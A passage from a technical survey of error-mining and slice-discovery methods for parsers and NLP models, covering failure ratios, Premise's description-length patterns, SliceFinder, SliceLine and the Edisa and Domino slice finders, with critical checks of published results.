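When they ranked words by the simple failure ratio instead, they judged only one of the top ten relevant. The others included the comma, the full stop and "de" (of). The comparison put the simple ratio at a disadvantage. Almost 40% of sentences failed, so even harmless words had high ratios, and multiplying these by the logarithm of frequency then favored the most common words. Van Noord had designed his measure for a parser that already handled over 90% of sentences.

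### What blame sharing assumes

The method assumes that each failed sentence fails because of exactly one of its words or word pairs. Sagot and de la Clergerie acknowledge that this is not always true. The simplification is reasonable for a hand-written grammar, where one missing dictionary entry can block the whole parse. The method requires only a list of texts, each marked as a success or failure, so anyone could apply it to a language model's right and wrong answers. But several mild difficulties might combine to cause a language model's error, and then looking for a single cause would be misleading.

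If two words in a sentence would each make the parser fail, the method can miss one of them. Suppose "a" fails on its own and "a b" also fails. The suspicion of b is 0.50 in the first round, 0.40 in the second and 0.33 in the third, and it keeps falling towards 0. The numbers are the same whether b is harmless or would make the parser fail even without a, since a is enough to make both sentences fail. The data therefore don't show whether b is harmless, and the same is true of z in the earlier example. A developer can find out by fixing the parser's handling of a and running the parser again. If "a b" still fails, b becomes the main suspect.

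A word that causes parse failures keeps a high suspicion score if it also occurs in failed sentences where no other word scores higher. The risk of blaming the wrong word is greatest when words almost always occur together, such as the parts of an idiom or the jargon of one kind of document.

A parse may also fail without any particular word causing the failure. Van Noord limited the parser to 20 seconds per sentence, and a parser can run out of time on a long sentence made of ordinary words. The method must still attribute the failure to something in the sentence, because it cannot represent a cause outside the text.

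Missing grammar rules cause a related problem. If a word usually occurs in a construction that the grammar lacks, its sentences will fail even though its dictionary entry is correct. Nicolas, Sagot and colleagues (2008), in *Computer aided correction and extension of a syntactic wide-coverage lexicon*, call such words "unfairly suspected". They compared two parsers that shared a dictionary but had different grammars. If both parsers fail on a word's sentences, its dictionary entry is more likely to be faulty. They also trained a classifier to recognize sequences of word classes that the grammar could not handle, and removed sentences containing them before searching for faulty entries.

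They then tested the remaining suspect words by replacing each with a wildcard, a placeholder that has a part of speech but fewer restrictions on how it can combine with other words, and running the parser again. If many of the failed sentences now parsed, the word's dictionary entry was probably the problem. The new parses also suggested a correction. For example, the entry for "livrer" (to deliver) did not allow for delivering something *to somebody*.

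This test is better evidence of a cause than any count, but it isn't conclusive, because a parser with fewer restrictions may find an analysis that makes no sense. Nicolas and colleagues therefore had a person review every correction.

### Longer sequences and word classes

Sagot and de la Clergerie looked only at single words and pairs. Kakkonen (2007), in *Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation*, notes that this mostly limits their method to finding problems in the dictionary, while van Noord's longer sequences can reveal a wider range of problems. Pairs can miss a phrase like the Dutch "de eerste de beste" (the first one you can find), whose words had low suspicions individually even though the sequence "eerste de beste" had a very high one.

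Adding every possible sequence would undermine blame sharing. If the second word of a three-word sentence causes parsing to fail, both pairs and the full triple contain that word, so every sentence containing any of these sequences also fails. Most of the blame that belongs to the single word would then be assigned to the sequences.

De Kok, Ma and van Noord (2009), in *A generalized method for iterative error mining in parsing results*, solved this by choosing the sequences before sharing the blame. Starting from each word, their program adds the next word only if the longer sequence has a higher failure ratio than both of the sequences that are one word shorter. Rare sequences often pass this test by luck, since a long sequence that occurs once, in a failed sentence, has a ratio of 1. The researchers therefore multiplied the ratio that the longer sequence has to beat by

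$$1 + e^{-n}$$

where $n$ is the number of failed sentences that contain the longer sequence. For a sequence with one failure the factor is 1.37, so it can never replace a shorter one whose ratio is above 0.73. With five failures the factor is only 1.007, and the penalty has almost disappeared.

They compared the methods on 7 million sentences from the Dutch Wikipedia, of which Alpino failed on 8.4%. For each method, they collected every sentence that contained at least one of the highest-ranked words or sequences. Precision was the share of the collected sentences that had failed, and recall was the share of all failed sentences that were collected. An F-score combined the two, with more weight on precision. The method of Sagot and de la Clergerie, applied to single words and pairs, reached an F-score of 0.4 with its top 5,134 entries, compared with 8,448 for the simple ratio.

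Without the penalty for rare sequences, including longer sequences made the results worse. With it, they beat single words and pairs for roughly the first 5,000 entries, which is more than most developers would read. But recall stayed low, and even 10,000 entries from the blame-sharing methods covered less than a sixth of the failed sentences.

The F-score is also an imperfect test of blame sharing, because a harmless word that occurs only in failed sentences improves precision and recall as much as one that causes the failures in those same sentences. The Wikipedia result therefore shows that blame sharing covers the failures with a shorter list, but not that the words on the list caused them. De Kok and colleagues had yet to check whether their score agreed with human judgment.

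Even a good list of words can obscure a simple pattern. In Flemish newspapers, de Kok and colleagues found 120 suspicious sequences containing "wegens" (because of), such as "wegens te breed" (because it is too wide) and "wegens niet rendabel" (because it is not profitable). They extended their program to try adding a part-of-speech tag before trying a specific word. A single pattern, "wegens" followed by a preposition and an adjective, then covered most of the 120. (The tagger apparently counted "te", here "too", as a preposition.) The experiment was preliminary and did not measure how much such patterns improved the F-score. But the pattern describes a construction, which is closer to a linguistic feature than a list of phrases is.

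### Mining trees

Word sequences miss patterns whose words are far apart. Gardent and Narayan (2012), in *Error Mining on Dependency Trees*, searched for parts of dependency trees instead. They were debugging a program that turns a tree into a phrase or sentence, the reverse of parsing. It failed on 8,361 of 24,995 noun phrases (33%). They used the simple failure ratio without blame sharing, and labeled the trees with words, parts of speech, grammatical relations or combinations of these.

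Two parts of speech occurred almost only in phrases that failed. The possessive "'s" occurred in 3,237 phrases that failed and one that succeeded, and conjunctions occurred in 1,774 that failed and 9 that succeeded. The possessives failed because the input attached "'s" to the owner's name, while the program required the name to be attached to "'s". The conjunctions failed because of one mistake in their shared definition. Fixing both problems reduced the failures to 3,401.

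Nouns occurred in 81% of the failed phrases, far more than possessives did. But nouns were slightly under-represented among failures, because phrases with a noun failed 30% of the time, less often than phrases overall.

Larger pieces of trees helped narrow down vague suspects. Phrases with numbers failed about 40% of the time, but that alone gives a developer little help in finding the cause. The larger patterns included "of 1991", "November 1" and "more than 10". The dictionary allowed numbers only as determiners, as in "ten books", but these phrases needed them as nouns.

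Ranked lists of trees are as repetitive as ranked lists of words. In one list, the five main problems were at ranks 1, 3, 15, 19 and 28, with variants of the same problems in between. *Error Mining with Suspicion Trees* (Narayan and Gardent, 2012) groups the variants by repeatedly splitting the data. The program finds the most suspicious pattern, separates the examples that contain it from those that don't, and then searches each group again. It therefore finds the second main problem among examples without the first, and it stops flagging harmless patterns that looked suspicious only because they often occurred with the first problem.

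The researchers repaired the problems at the top, ran the program again and built a new tree, which could reveal problems that earlier ones had hidden. After several rounds, the failure rate on four-word noun phrases had fallen from 25.3% to 2.1%. With these repairs in place, 72.1% of whole sentences still failed, and further repairs reduced this only to 61.2%. Coordination was again among the top suspects, although the researchers had already corrected it once. The program could now produce "John and Mary like beans" but still failed on "I cooked and ate beans", where two verbs share an object.

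## Finding a small set of patterns that separates errors from correct cases

Error mining gives every word or sequence its own score, so a single problem, such as one Dutch proverb, can fill ten rows of the list. The repetition gets much worse when a pattern can combine words from anywhere in a text. A question of ten different words contains 1,023 combinations. If a model fails on questions with "how" and "many", it will probably also fail on those with "how", "many" and "people", and on those with "how", "many" and "are". Each combination that occurs often enough will pass a significance test. Correcting for the number of tests removes patterns that arise by chance, but these remain because they are real associations, even though they all describe the same problem.

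*Hashing for Fast Pattern Set Selection* (2025) calls this the "pattern explosion problem". The popular solution is to search for a set of patterns in which each one adds something the others don't cover. Premise, the program Hedderich and colleagues used to summarize a name finder's errors in 190 patterns, works this way. They also ran it on the errors of Visual7W, a 2016 model that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures. Premise returned 29 patterns for errors and 26 for correct answers, while a program that lists statistically significant word combinations returned 575 patterns and a decision tree returned 4,309.

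### How a pattern pays for itself

Premise relies on the principle of *minimum description length*, according to which the best explanation of a dataset is the one that compresses it most. Imagine sending the texts to someone who already knows which of them the model got wrong. For each word, we have to say which texts contain it. If the word occurs in $n$ of $N$ texts, there are $\binom{N}{n}$ possibilities, and picking out one of them takes $\log_2\binom{N}{n}$ bits. If the word is more common among the errors, it is cheaper to describe the errors and the correct cases separately. With $E$ errors, of which $a$ contain the word, the two code lengths are:

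$$L_{\text{together}} = \log_2\binom{N}{n} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{separate}} = \log_2\binom{E}{a} + \log_2\binom{N-E}{n-a}$$

In the earlier table, passives occur in 200 of 1,000 sentences and in 40 of the 100 errors. Describing all the sentences together takes 716.9 bits. Describing them separately takes 93.5 bits for the errors and 602.8 for the correct cases, which saves 20.6 bits. The saving equals $-\log_2 P(a)$, where $P(a)$ is the chance that a random shuffle gives exactly this table. For a single word, Premise therefore measures the same thing as a permutation test, but in bits.

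The recipient also needs to know which patterns we are using, and describing them takes bits too. Premise looks for the set of patterns $M$ that minimizes the total

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

where $L(M)$ is the length of the description of the patterns and $L(D \mid M)$ is the length of the description of the texts $D$ once the recipient has the patterns. If the feature in our table is one of 1,000 candidate words, adding it to the set costs about 27 bits, which is more than it saves. If it is one of 38 linguistic features, it costs about 20 bits and barely pays for itself. The price rises with the number of candidates, and this gives some protection against coincidences. More data also helps. With 2,000 sentences and the same percentages, the saving would be about 38 bits, enough to justify the pattern even among 1,000 words.

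The same accounting discourages redundant patterns. Once "how many" is in the set, adding "how many people" saves little, because it would mean describing many of the same questions again.

### Why Premise also needs a significance test

Word pairs can save bits simply because their words often occur together. "How" and "many" are an example, since describing the pair once takes fewer bits than describing each word. Suppose "how" occurs in 150 of 1,000 questions, "many" in 120 and both in 100, and the pair is equally common among errors and correct cases. By Premise's formula, adding the pair still shortens the description of the questions by about 248 bits. A search that only minimized description length would therefore fill the set with common phrases.

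Premise excludes most of them by requiring each candidate to have a p-value below 0.01 on Fisher's exact test, the same hypergeometric calculation that gave the p-value for the passives. In an experiment with planted patterns, described below, Premise scored above 0.92 with this filter and 0.3 to 0.4 without it.

The filter is also a weak point because it doesn't correct for the number of candidates. Hedderich and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that a pattern that passes by chance must still shorten the description. That is a good answer for single words but less convincing for common phrases. Up to one in a hundred phrases unrelated to the errors will pass the test by luck, and the bits saved because their words occur together may then get them into the set.

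The search proceeds as follows:

1. Start with an empty set of patterns, and describe each word on its own without regard to the errors.
2. Form candidates from single words, pairs of words, an existing pattern plus a word, and pairs of existing patterns. Drop those whose parts rarely occur together.
3. Drop candidates that fail Fisher's test, and calculate how much each of the others would shorten the total description.
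4. Add the candidate that shortens it most. If it extends or merges existing patterns, remove the ones it came from.
5. Repeat until no candidate shortens the description.

This search is greedy, meaning it takes the best available step each time, so it may miss a better set. But there are far too many possible sets to try them all.

Patterns can also contain alternatives, of which exactly one must occur, such as "what" with "color", "colors" or "colour". Without alternatives, the evidence for one problem would be split among several spellings, each perhaps too rare to justify a pattern of its own. Premise finds alternatives using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. This sometimes groups words that require very different abilities from a model. One Visual7W pattern consists of "what", "does" and one of "say", "like", "think", "know"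 or "want". It would match "what does the sign say", which requires reading, but also "what does the dog want", which does not.

### Recovering planted patterns

Nobody knows the complete set of true error patterns for a real model, so Hedderich and colleagues tested Premise on patterns they had inserted themselves. They took about 3,400 English sentences and inserted 12 patterns of random words, each into about 150 sentences. They labeled the sentences containing a pattern as errors. To make the task harder, they labeled up to 40% of these sentences as correct in one series of tests, and in another they labeled up to 20% of sentences as errors although they contained no pattern. Premise's F1 score, calculated here for patterns instead of names, stayed above 0.92. For patterns with alternatives, it was close to 0.9.

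This test was easy in one respect, because the words of a planted pattern never occurred together in the original sentences, whereas "how" and "many" occur together in plenty of questions that a model gets right.

*What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test with more natural phrases. A language model wrote emails from a student to a professor, and the researchers replaced formal phrases with informal ones in half of them. The search had to find both the replaced phrases and their replacements, some up to ten words long. Premise's F1 was 0.37, and the three other methods that could handle this much text scored 0. In many of its misses, Premise found only part of a phrase, such as "hope", "email", "finds" and "well" without "I" and "you". With credit for partial matches, its precision was 0.9 and its recall 0.7. An analyst can therefore expect most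 reported patterns to reflect real differences, but some will be incomplete, and the search will miss some differences, especially rare ones.

### What the patterns revealed about two picture models

Visual7W chose the right answer out of four only 54% of the time, and its patterns suggested several reasons:

| Words in the pattern | Example | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "how", "many" | how many elephants are there | Counting |
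| "what" and "color", "colors" or "colour" | what color is the bench | Recognizing colors |
| "left", "to" | what can be seen to the left | Locating objects |
| "on", "wall", "hanging" | what is hanging on the wall | Identifying objects |
| A placeholder for words outside the model's vocabulary | how are the (unknown word) covered | Rare words |

The third column is a human interpretation. The interpretation for counting has independent support, because other researchers had already identified the problem by hand, as Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*.

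Patterns in correct answers can be just as useful as patterns in errors. Questions about who took the photo look difficult, but the answer was nearly always "photographer". Questions about the time on a clock were also over-represented among the correct cases, but the expected answer was usually the placeholder for unknown words, so the model got credit without telling the time. A search limited to errors would have missed both faults in the test.

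Premise can use any yes-or-no feature, not just words. When Hedderich and colleagues added the correct answer as a feature, Premise split questions with "when" into two groups. Visual7W tended to be right if the answer was "daytime" or "nighttime" and wrong if it was "morning", "afternoon", "evening" or "lunchtime". An explanation that only mentioned "when" would have grouped the easy task of telling day from night with the harder one of identifying the time of day.

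LXMERT, a newer model from 2019, also had trouble with counting, but Premise found no patterns for color or position among its errors. Hedderich and colleagues suggest that LXMERT handled these better. They may be right, but the missing patterns are weak evidence, because Premise leaves out patterns that are too rare or too weakly linked to the errors to justify including them. The two models also answered different sets of questions. Comparing each model's error rate on color questions would be a more direct check.

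### What the name finder's improvement shows

The name finder had an F1 of 0.93 on CoNLL-2003, the dataset it was trained on, but only 0.61 on OntoNotes, which covers a wider range of topics. Premise searched 16,000 OntoNotes sentences containing 23,000 different words and found 190 patterns. These included the codes that OntoNotes uses for brackets, the possessive "'s" and the pair "Wall" and "Street". The brackets pointed to a difference in how the two datasets' text was prepared, and the other two patterns pointed to different rules for labeling names. These patterns reflect mismatches between the datasets, so they don't show that the model failed because the sentences were hard to understand.

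Further training on sentences with the 50 strongest patterns gave an average score of 0.67, against 0.62 for random sentences. The researchers trained on 240 sentences and repeated the draw 20 times. The standard errors of the two averages were only 0.003 and 0.005, so the gain was not due to a lucky draw.

But the gain doesn't show that the patterns explain the errors. A random sentence may contain no names, while a sentence with "Wall Street" gives the model at least one labeling decision to learn from. A stricter test would compare the chosen sentences with random ones that the model also gets wrong, or that contain as many names. If those also raised the score to 0.67, the specific words would have added nothing.

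The gain was also measured for all 50 patterns together, so a few of them may account for most of it. Because F1 measures agreement with the gold labels, a model could raise its score by learning to skip names that the dataset had left unlabeled, like those in the Bible passages. Finally, the researchers appear to have measured the improvement on the same sentences where they found the patterns. That would favor the patterns over random sentences, and a fresh holdout set would remove this advantage.

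### Searching combinations of features

Several tools search for combinations of features directly. They come from work on data tables, but can also handle a table of linguistic features. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe SliceFinder, which looks for slices such as "passive and longer than 20 words". It begins with single conditions and checks whether the model's errors are significantly worse inside the slice than outside, and whether the *effect size* is large enough:

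$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\bar e_S - \bar e_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}}$$

Here $\bar e_S$ and $\bar e_{\text{rest}}$ are the average errors inside and outside the slice, and $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_{\text{rest}}^2$ are the variances of the errors in each group. An effect size of 1 means the two averages differ by about one standard deviation. SliceFinder reports slices that pass both checks. It adds conditions only to slices that fail, so if it reports "passive" it will not also report "passive and long".

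This rule still allows redundant findings when different features pick out the same examples. For a model that predicted people's incomes from census data, three of SliceFinder's top five slices were married people (14,065 examples), husbands (12,463) and wives (1,406). Linguistic features overlap in the same way. Relative clauses make sentences longer and their parse trees deeper, so one difficulty with relative clauses could appear as three findings.

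Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that SliceFinder's rule can also hide the worst slices. Suppose a model does badly on passives and much worse on passives with a "by" phrase. SliceFinder would report the passives and never examine the narrower group. Their own program, SliceLine, examines both and gives each slice a score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right)$$

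The first part rewards a slice whose average error $\bar e_S$ is higher than the overall average $\bar e$. The second penalizes a slice whose size $|S|$ is small relative to the dataset's $n$ examples. The analyst chooses the weight $\alpha$. Adding a condition to a slice can never increase its number of examples or its total error, so SliceLine can calculate an upper limit for the scores of narrower slices and skip those that can't reach the top of the list. It is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices, but several of them may cover mostly the same examples.

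Neither SliceFinder nor SliceLine suits a search over a whole vocabulary. In Hedderich and colleagues' experiments, SliceFinder did not finish any run within 12 hours. SliceLine by default ignores slices with fewer than 32 examples or less than 1% of the data. In one very large dataset, only 209 of 75.6 million feature values were common enough, and most words in a vocabulary would also be too rare. Both programs could handle a list of 38 features.

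Sagadeeva and Boehm considered false discoveries unlikely because slices must meet a minimum size and people inspect the results. That may be too optimistic, since Repantis and colleagues used SliceLine on two public benchmarks and got high-error slices, but their own checks confirmed no pattern in either benchmark.

### Rules that remove the errors they cover

Gao and colleagues reduce redundancy in a different way. Their program selects the 100 features most strongly associated with errors, learns rules from them, and keeps only the rules where at least 60% of matching questions are errors. It then removes the questions these rules cover and starts again, for up to 50 rounds. Finally, it checks each rule on a held-out tenth of the data and discards any that fall below the same 60% threshold there.

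For ViLBERT, a 2019 model that answers questions about pictures, 404 rules covered 14.1% of the errors. For RoBERTa on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, 81 rules covered 60.8%. The second result is more fragile despite its higher coverage. The published percentages are consistent with a total of about 283 errors, which leaves roughly two covered errors per rule. The rule that combines "where" with a chordate seems to cover three. A tenth of such a small dataset is hardly enough to confirm rules like these.

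The picture rules were more informative. ViLBERT was wrong on 82.7% of "what" questions that mentioned letters or similar units of language, and on 90.7% of "what time" questions about pictures with a clock. Other rules revealed problems with the scoring. ViLBERT was marked wrong on every question that began with "where are the" and mentioned clothing, including one where it answered "field" and the expected answer was "soccer field".

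Gao and colleagues used the rules to pick out questions that seemed to require reading text in pictures, and sent them to a second model designed for that. This tests the explanation more directly than extra training does, because it supplies the ability that the first model supposedly lacks. Overall accuracy rose only from 69.64% to 69.82%, but the rules redirected just 3.86% of the questions, so accuracy on those must have risen by about five points. The gain supports the explanation, but most of the errors on these questions remained, perhaps because the second model was also poor at reading such text.

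Whether a method reports a feature at all depends heavily on its definition of a problem. The methods would treat the passives in the earlier table very differently:

| Method | Requirement | Value for the passives | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SliceFinder | Effect size of at least 0.4, as in its main experiments | 0.37 | No |
| SliceLine, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Score above 0 | −1.5 | No |
| SliceLine, $\alpha = 0.95$ | Score above 0 | 0.75 | Yes, if few slices score higher |
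| Gao and colleagues' rules | Error rate of at least 60% | 20% | No |
| Premise, 1,000 candidates | Saving greater than about 27 bits | 20.6 bits | No |
| Premise, 38 candidates | Saving greater than about 20 bits | 20.6 bits | Yes, barely |

A feature's absence from a report is therefore poor evidence that the model handles it well. Even an association that would arise by chance in only one of a million shuffles can miss most of these thresholds.

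### Patterns in the errors of large language models

In 2025 and 2026, work on large language models extended pattern mining beyond the words of the question. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich and colleagues used Premise to compare the outputs of two prompts or two models. This requires no gold labels, but a person has to decide which of the differences it finds are errors. They found one clear error when they asked a model for its opinions while giving it different personalities. The pattern "You", "you" and "believe" showed that one personality sometimes made the model answer on the reader's behalf, although the prompt asked for the model's own view.

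They also tested whether people need a pattern to spot differences between texts, by showing participants two sets of ten short texts about a harvest. The only systematic difference was in the crops mentioned, such as corn in one set and maize or beans in the other. Without a pattern, only 25% of participants noticed this difference, and 54% reported other differences that were random variation. More participants found the real difference when they could see the pattern.

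If a program can check a model's outputs, it can also sort the errors before looking for patterns. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) draws samples from a model, uses a checker to find the invalid ones, and groups them by type of error. It then learns patterns for each type separately, so that unrelated errors don't obscure each other.

*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) looks for rules about the documents a model receives with a question. In one example, a model recommends an ineffective medical treatment whenever a particular document is among its sources. Adding more documents to this rule keeps it valid but makes it redundant, just as "how many people" is redundant after "how many". The method runs the model with different combinations of documents, so its rules are better evidence of a cause than counts from a fixed set of answers.

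Topic labels are another source of patterns. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) grouped questions by shared topic labels and found, for various models and datasets, groups that had high error rates and were large enough to matter. Because these groups are known in advance, researchers can use them to test whether an automatic search finds real weaknesses.

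## Finding error slices first and naming their features afterwards

The searches described so far start from a list of candidate features and miss whatever the list leaves out. An alternative is to group the texts first, without any list, and then look for what the texts have in common in the groups where the model does worst.

Much of the early work on this approach dealt with images, which contain no words to count. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how some programs for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to look for chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. These programs often made errors on patients without a drain. If nobody has recorded which X-rays show a drain, an analyst can't calculate the error rate for patients without one.

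Hua and colleagues adapted the approach to text. Their program Edisa forms the slices, and their benchmark DEIM ("Discover, Explain, Improve") tests whether the slices predict errors on new texts, can be explained by linguistic features, and help improve the model. They published the final version in 2023 and tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, a 2020 model of similar size. The results therefore come from older models, but later work still uses the same two steps.

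### How Edisa forms slices

Edisa represents each text by three sets of numbers. One is an *embedding*, a list of numbers like the word vectors that Premise uses, but for a whole text. The large version of BERT produces 1,024 numbers, and Edisa compresses them to 128. Another set contains the model's confidence in each possible answer. The last is the gap between the gold label and those confidences:

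$$E = Y - \hat Y$$

The gap between a sentence's true label and the model's predicted probabilities shows how wrong the model was and in which direction. Suppose a CoLA sentence is ungrammatical, which we write as $Y = (1, 0)$. If BERT gives "ungrammatical" a probability of 20% and "grammatical" 80%, the gap is $(0.8, -0.8)$. If it gives "ungrammatical" 90%, the gap is only $(0.1, -0.1)$.

Edisa assumes that the texts come from a fixed number of groups, 128 in the main experiments. Within each group, each set of numbers follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve, here in many dimensions) with its own center and spread. The program scores how well a text $d$ fits a group $S_j$ with a weighted likelihood:

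$$L(d, S_j) = P(S_j)\; P(Z_d \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\; P(E_d \mid S_j)^{\lambda_E}\; P(\hat Y_d \mid S_j)^{\lambda_Y}$$

Here $P(S_j)$ is the share of texts that belong to the group, and $Z_d$ is the embedding. The program starts with rough guesses for the groups. It then alternates between calculating how well each text fits each group and recalculating the groups' centers and spreads from the texts that fit them. Finally, each text goes to the group with the highest score:

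$$\text{slice}(d) = \arg\max_j L(d, S_j)$$

The analyst chooses the weights $\gamma$, $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_Y$, which largely determine what kind of groups the method finds. Suppose a text's embedding is 100 times as likely in slice A as in slice B, but its gap is 10 times as likely in B, and everything else is equal. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda_E = 0.1$, the embedding favors A by a factor of 100 and the gap favors B by only 1.3, so the text goes to A. With $\gamma = 0.15$ and $\lambda_E = 1$, the embedding favors A by a factor of only 2 and the gap favors B by 10, so the text goes to B. The first setting groups similar texts. The second groups similar mistakes, and Hua and colleagues used it when they looked for features to explain errors.

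A slice counts as an error slice if the model's accuracy on it is below a threshold. The first version of *Discover, Explanation, Improvement* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) gives the threshold as 50% for most datasets, where overall accuracy was around 75%. It was 40% for MNLI, a test of entailment, and 30% for SST-5, which asks for the sentiment of a sentence on a five-point scale. Edisa therefore reports a slice only if the model is wrong on it more often than right. The passives in the earlier table, with an accuracy of 80%, are well above all three thresholds.

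### Predicting errors on new texts

Without gold labels, Edisa can't calculate the gap, so it goes through every possible label and adds up the likelihoods of the resulting gaps. If the text then falls into an error slice, Edisa flags it as a probable error.

Across nine datasets, an average of 63% of the texts Edisa flagged were ones BERT got wrong, compared with 51% when the same number of texts were picked for BERT's lowest confidence. This is a real improvement, but some of the counts behind it are small. On CoLA, Edisa flagged 38 of 1,043 test sentences, and BERT got 24 of them wrong, compared with 21 for the confidence method. Edisa found only about a tenth of BERT's errors on that dataset.

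The results were also sensitive to the settings. When Hua and colleagues compressed the CoLA embeddings to 256 numbers instead of 128, Edisa flagged four sentences, only one of which was an error. When they raised $\lambda_E$ from 0.1 to 1, it flagged 120, of which 40% were errors, fewer than the confidence method found. They attribute this to overfitting, since a high $\lambda_E$ makes the slices depend on gold labels that new texts don't have. But they used $\lambda_E = 1$ to explain errors, so the slices they explained linguistically are different from the ones that predicted errors well.

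One of DEIM's tests of improvement reverses the model's answer on flagged texts. This raised BERT's accuracy by 2.8 points on average, but most of the gain came from two datasets of possibly toxic comments, where accuracy rose by about 10 and 12 points. On the six datasets that weren't about toxicity, it rose by 1.1 points at most. The procedure never uses a linguistic feature, so even a large gain would not show that the features explain anything.

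### How Domino differs

Domino, the program that Hua and colleagues compared with Edisa, also combines an embedding with information about the model's answers. It treats the gold label and the prediction as two separate categories and doesn't calculate a gap between them:

$$L(d, S_j) = P(S_j)\; P(Z_d \mid S_j)\; P(Y_d \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat Y_d \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

In Domino, a high $\gamma$ makes each slice more likely to contain one kind of error, such as false alarms. In Edisa, $\gamma$ has the opposite effect because it weights the embedding. Hua and colleagues report that Edisa is easier to tune because all its distributions are Gaussian. They adjusted Domino's settings by hand for text because the original settings were for images.

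Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with a known weak group, using photos, X-rays and recordings of brain activity but no text. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues describe one example in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*. They selected photos of celebrities so that people with neckties usually wore glasses, and trained a model to detect neckties. The model was correct for 99% of all people without a tie, but for only 52% of people without a tie who wore glasses. Without any labels for glasses, Domino found a slice whose ten highest-ranked photos all showed people with glasses and no tie.

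Domino found the weak group in 36% of the 1,235 cases, 12 percentage points better than earlier methods, but it still missed most of the groups. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a newer program for images, still compares its descriptions of slices with Domino's.

Some of the weak groups came from a misleading correlation, like the one between ties and glasses. On photos with this kind of group, a method that sorted examples only by gold label and prediction beat Domino. It put all the false alarms in one slice, which probably worked because the correlation was strong enough that most of them belonged to the planted group. A method that merely collects errors can therefore score well on a test with planted groups.

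Domino names its slices by comparing them with thousands of phrases, using an embedding that places pictures and text in the same space. It ranked the correct name first in 35% to 41% of the photo cases, depending on the type of group. When analyzing language errors, a phrase close in meaning to a slice would more naturally describe a topic than a grammatical property. DEIM uses a list of features instead of phrases.

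### Attaching a feature to a slice

DEIM attaches one of its 38 linguistic features to an error slice if a permutation test gives $p < 0.05$ and the feature's average is higher inside the slice than outside. With up to 128 slices to test, some features will pass by chance. The texts inside a slice may also differ from those outside in many other ways.

Suppose 20 of the 100 sentences in a slice contain a negation, compared with 90 of the 900 sentences outside it. If we shuffled the sentences, the slice would contain 11 sentences with a negation on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The slice therefore passes the test easily and gets the label "negation", although 80 of its sentences contain no negation.

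### The planted-feature test

To test whether a program can find such features, Hua and colleagues built sets of sentences around one feature at a time. For negation, they took sentences that contained a negation and that the model got wrong, and mixed them with an equal number drawn at random from the dataset. They then ran Edisa on the mixture and counted how many of the planted sentences landed in error slices.

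| | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Edisa | 19.4% | 59.1% |
| Domino | 19.1% | 53.5% |

Precision is the share of sentences in the error slices that were planted, and recall is the share of planted sentences that landed there. Edisa did slightly better on both measures, but the trivial method of putting every sentence into a single slice should do far better than either method. Half of the sentences are planted, so precision would be 50% and recall 100%. The slice would also qualify as an error slice, because the model is wrong on all the planted sentences and, on most datasets, right on about three quarters of the others, which gives an accuracy of around 38%.

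We could also put only the errors into the slice, since the programs have the gold labels in this test. Like the previous method, this doesn't require recognizing negation. For every 100 planted sentences, the slice would also contain about 25 errors from the random half, so precision would be around 80%, again with a recall of 100%.

The published scores also don't fit the description of the test. If half the sentences are planted and each sentence belongs to one slice, precision must be at least half of recall. For example, a program that finds 60% of the planted sentences can at worst also select every unplanted one, which gives a precision of 37.5%, above the 30% minimum. The same rule holds for averages over features and datasets. Edisa's recall of 59.1% would therefore require a precision of at least 29.6%, but the reported value is 19.4%. Either the sets contained a smaller share of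 planted sentences than described, or Hua and colleagues calculated precision differently. We therefore can't say exactly what the trivial methods would have scored on the actual test.

The paper's prose and its table of results disagree as well. Hua and colleagues write that Edisa beat Domino on every dataset except SST-2, a test of positive or negative sentiment, where Domino's F1 was 0.02 higher. In the table, Edisa leads on SST-2, by 10.2 to 9.1. Domino instead leads on two of the toxic-comment datasets:

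| Dataset | Edisa F1 | Domino F1 | Edisa recall | Domino recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 10.2 | 9.1 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| Comments about gender | 67.6 | 68.3 | 95.1 | 99.5 |
| Comments about race | 44.2 | 45.2 | 88.4 | 99.3 |

The sentence about SST-2 is probably left over from the first version, in which Hua and colleagues reported F1 scores of 8.94 for Domino and 8.92 for Edisa. They also write that Edisa had higher recall in all cases, which contradicts the tables in both versions. Edisa still has the higher average F1 over all nine datasets, but by only about one point.

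A planted sentence counts as found if it is in any error slice. A program could spread the negated sentences over dozens of slices and still get a perfect score, so even a perfect score would not show that it had grouped sentences by the planted feature.

### What "this slice is about negation" means

For real data, where nobody knows the correct explanation, Hua and colleagues use two other scores. *Homogeneity* is the share of sentences in a slice that both contain the attached feature and are errors. *Completeness* is the share of all errors with that feature that lie in slices labelled with it. The published definition of homogeneity is unclear about what to divide by, but in the first version of the paper, Hua and colleagues divide by the size of the slice.

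| Dataset | Edisa: homogeneity | Edisa: completeness | Domino: homogeneity | Domino: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 13.2% | 78.8% | 7.8% | 74.2% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 3.8% | 60.1% | 2.9% | 67.1% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 2.4% | 57.3% | 2.0% | 69.5% |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five levels) | 14.2% | 67.8% | 13.6% | 68.8% |
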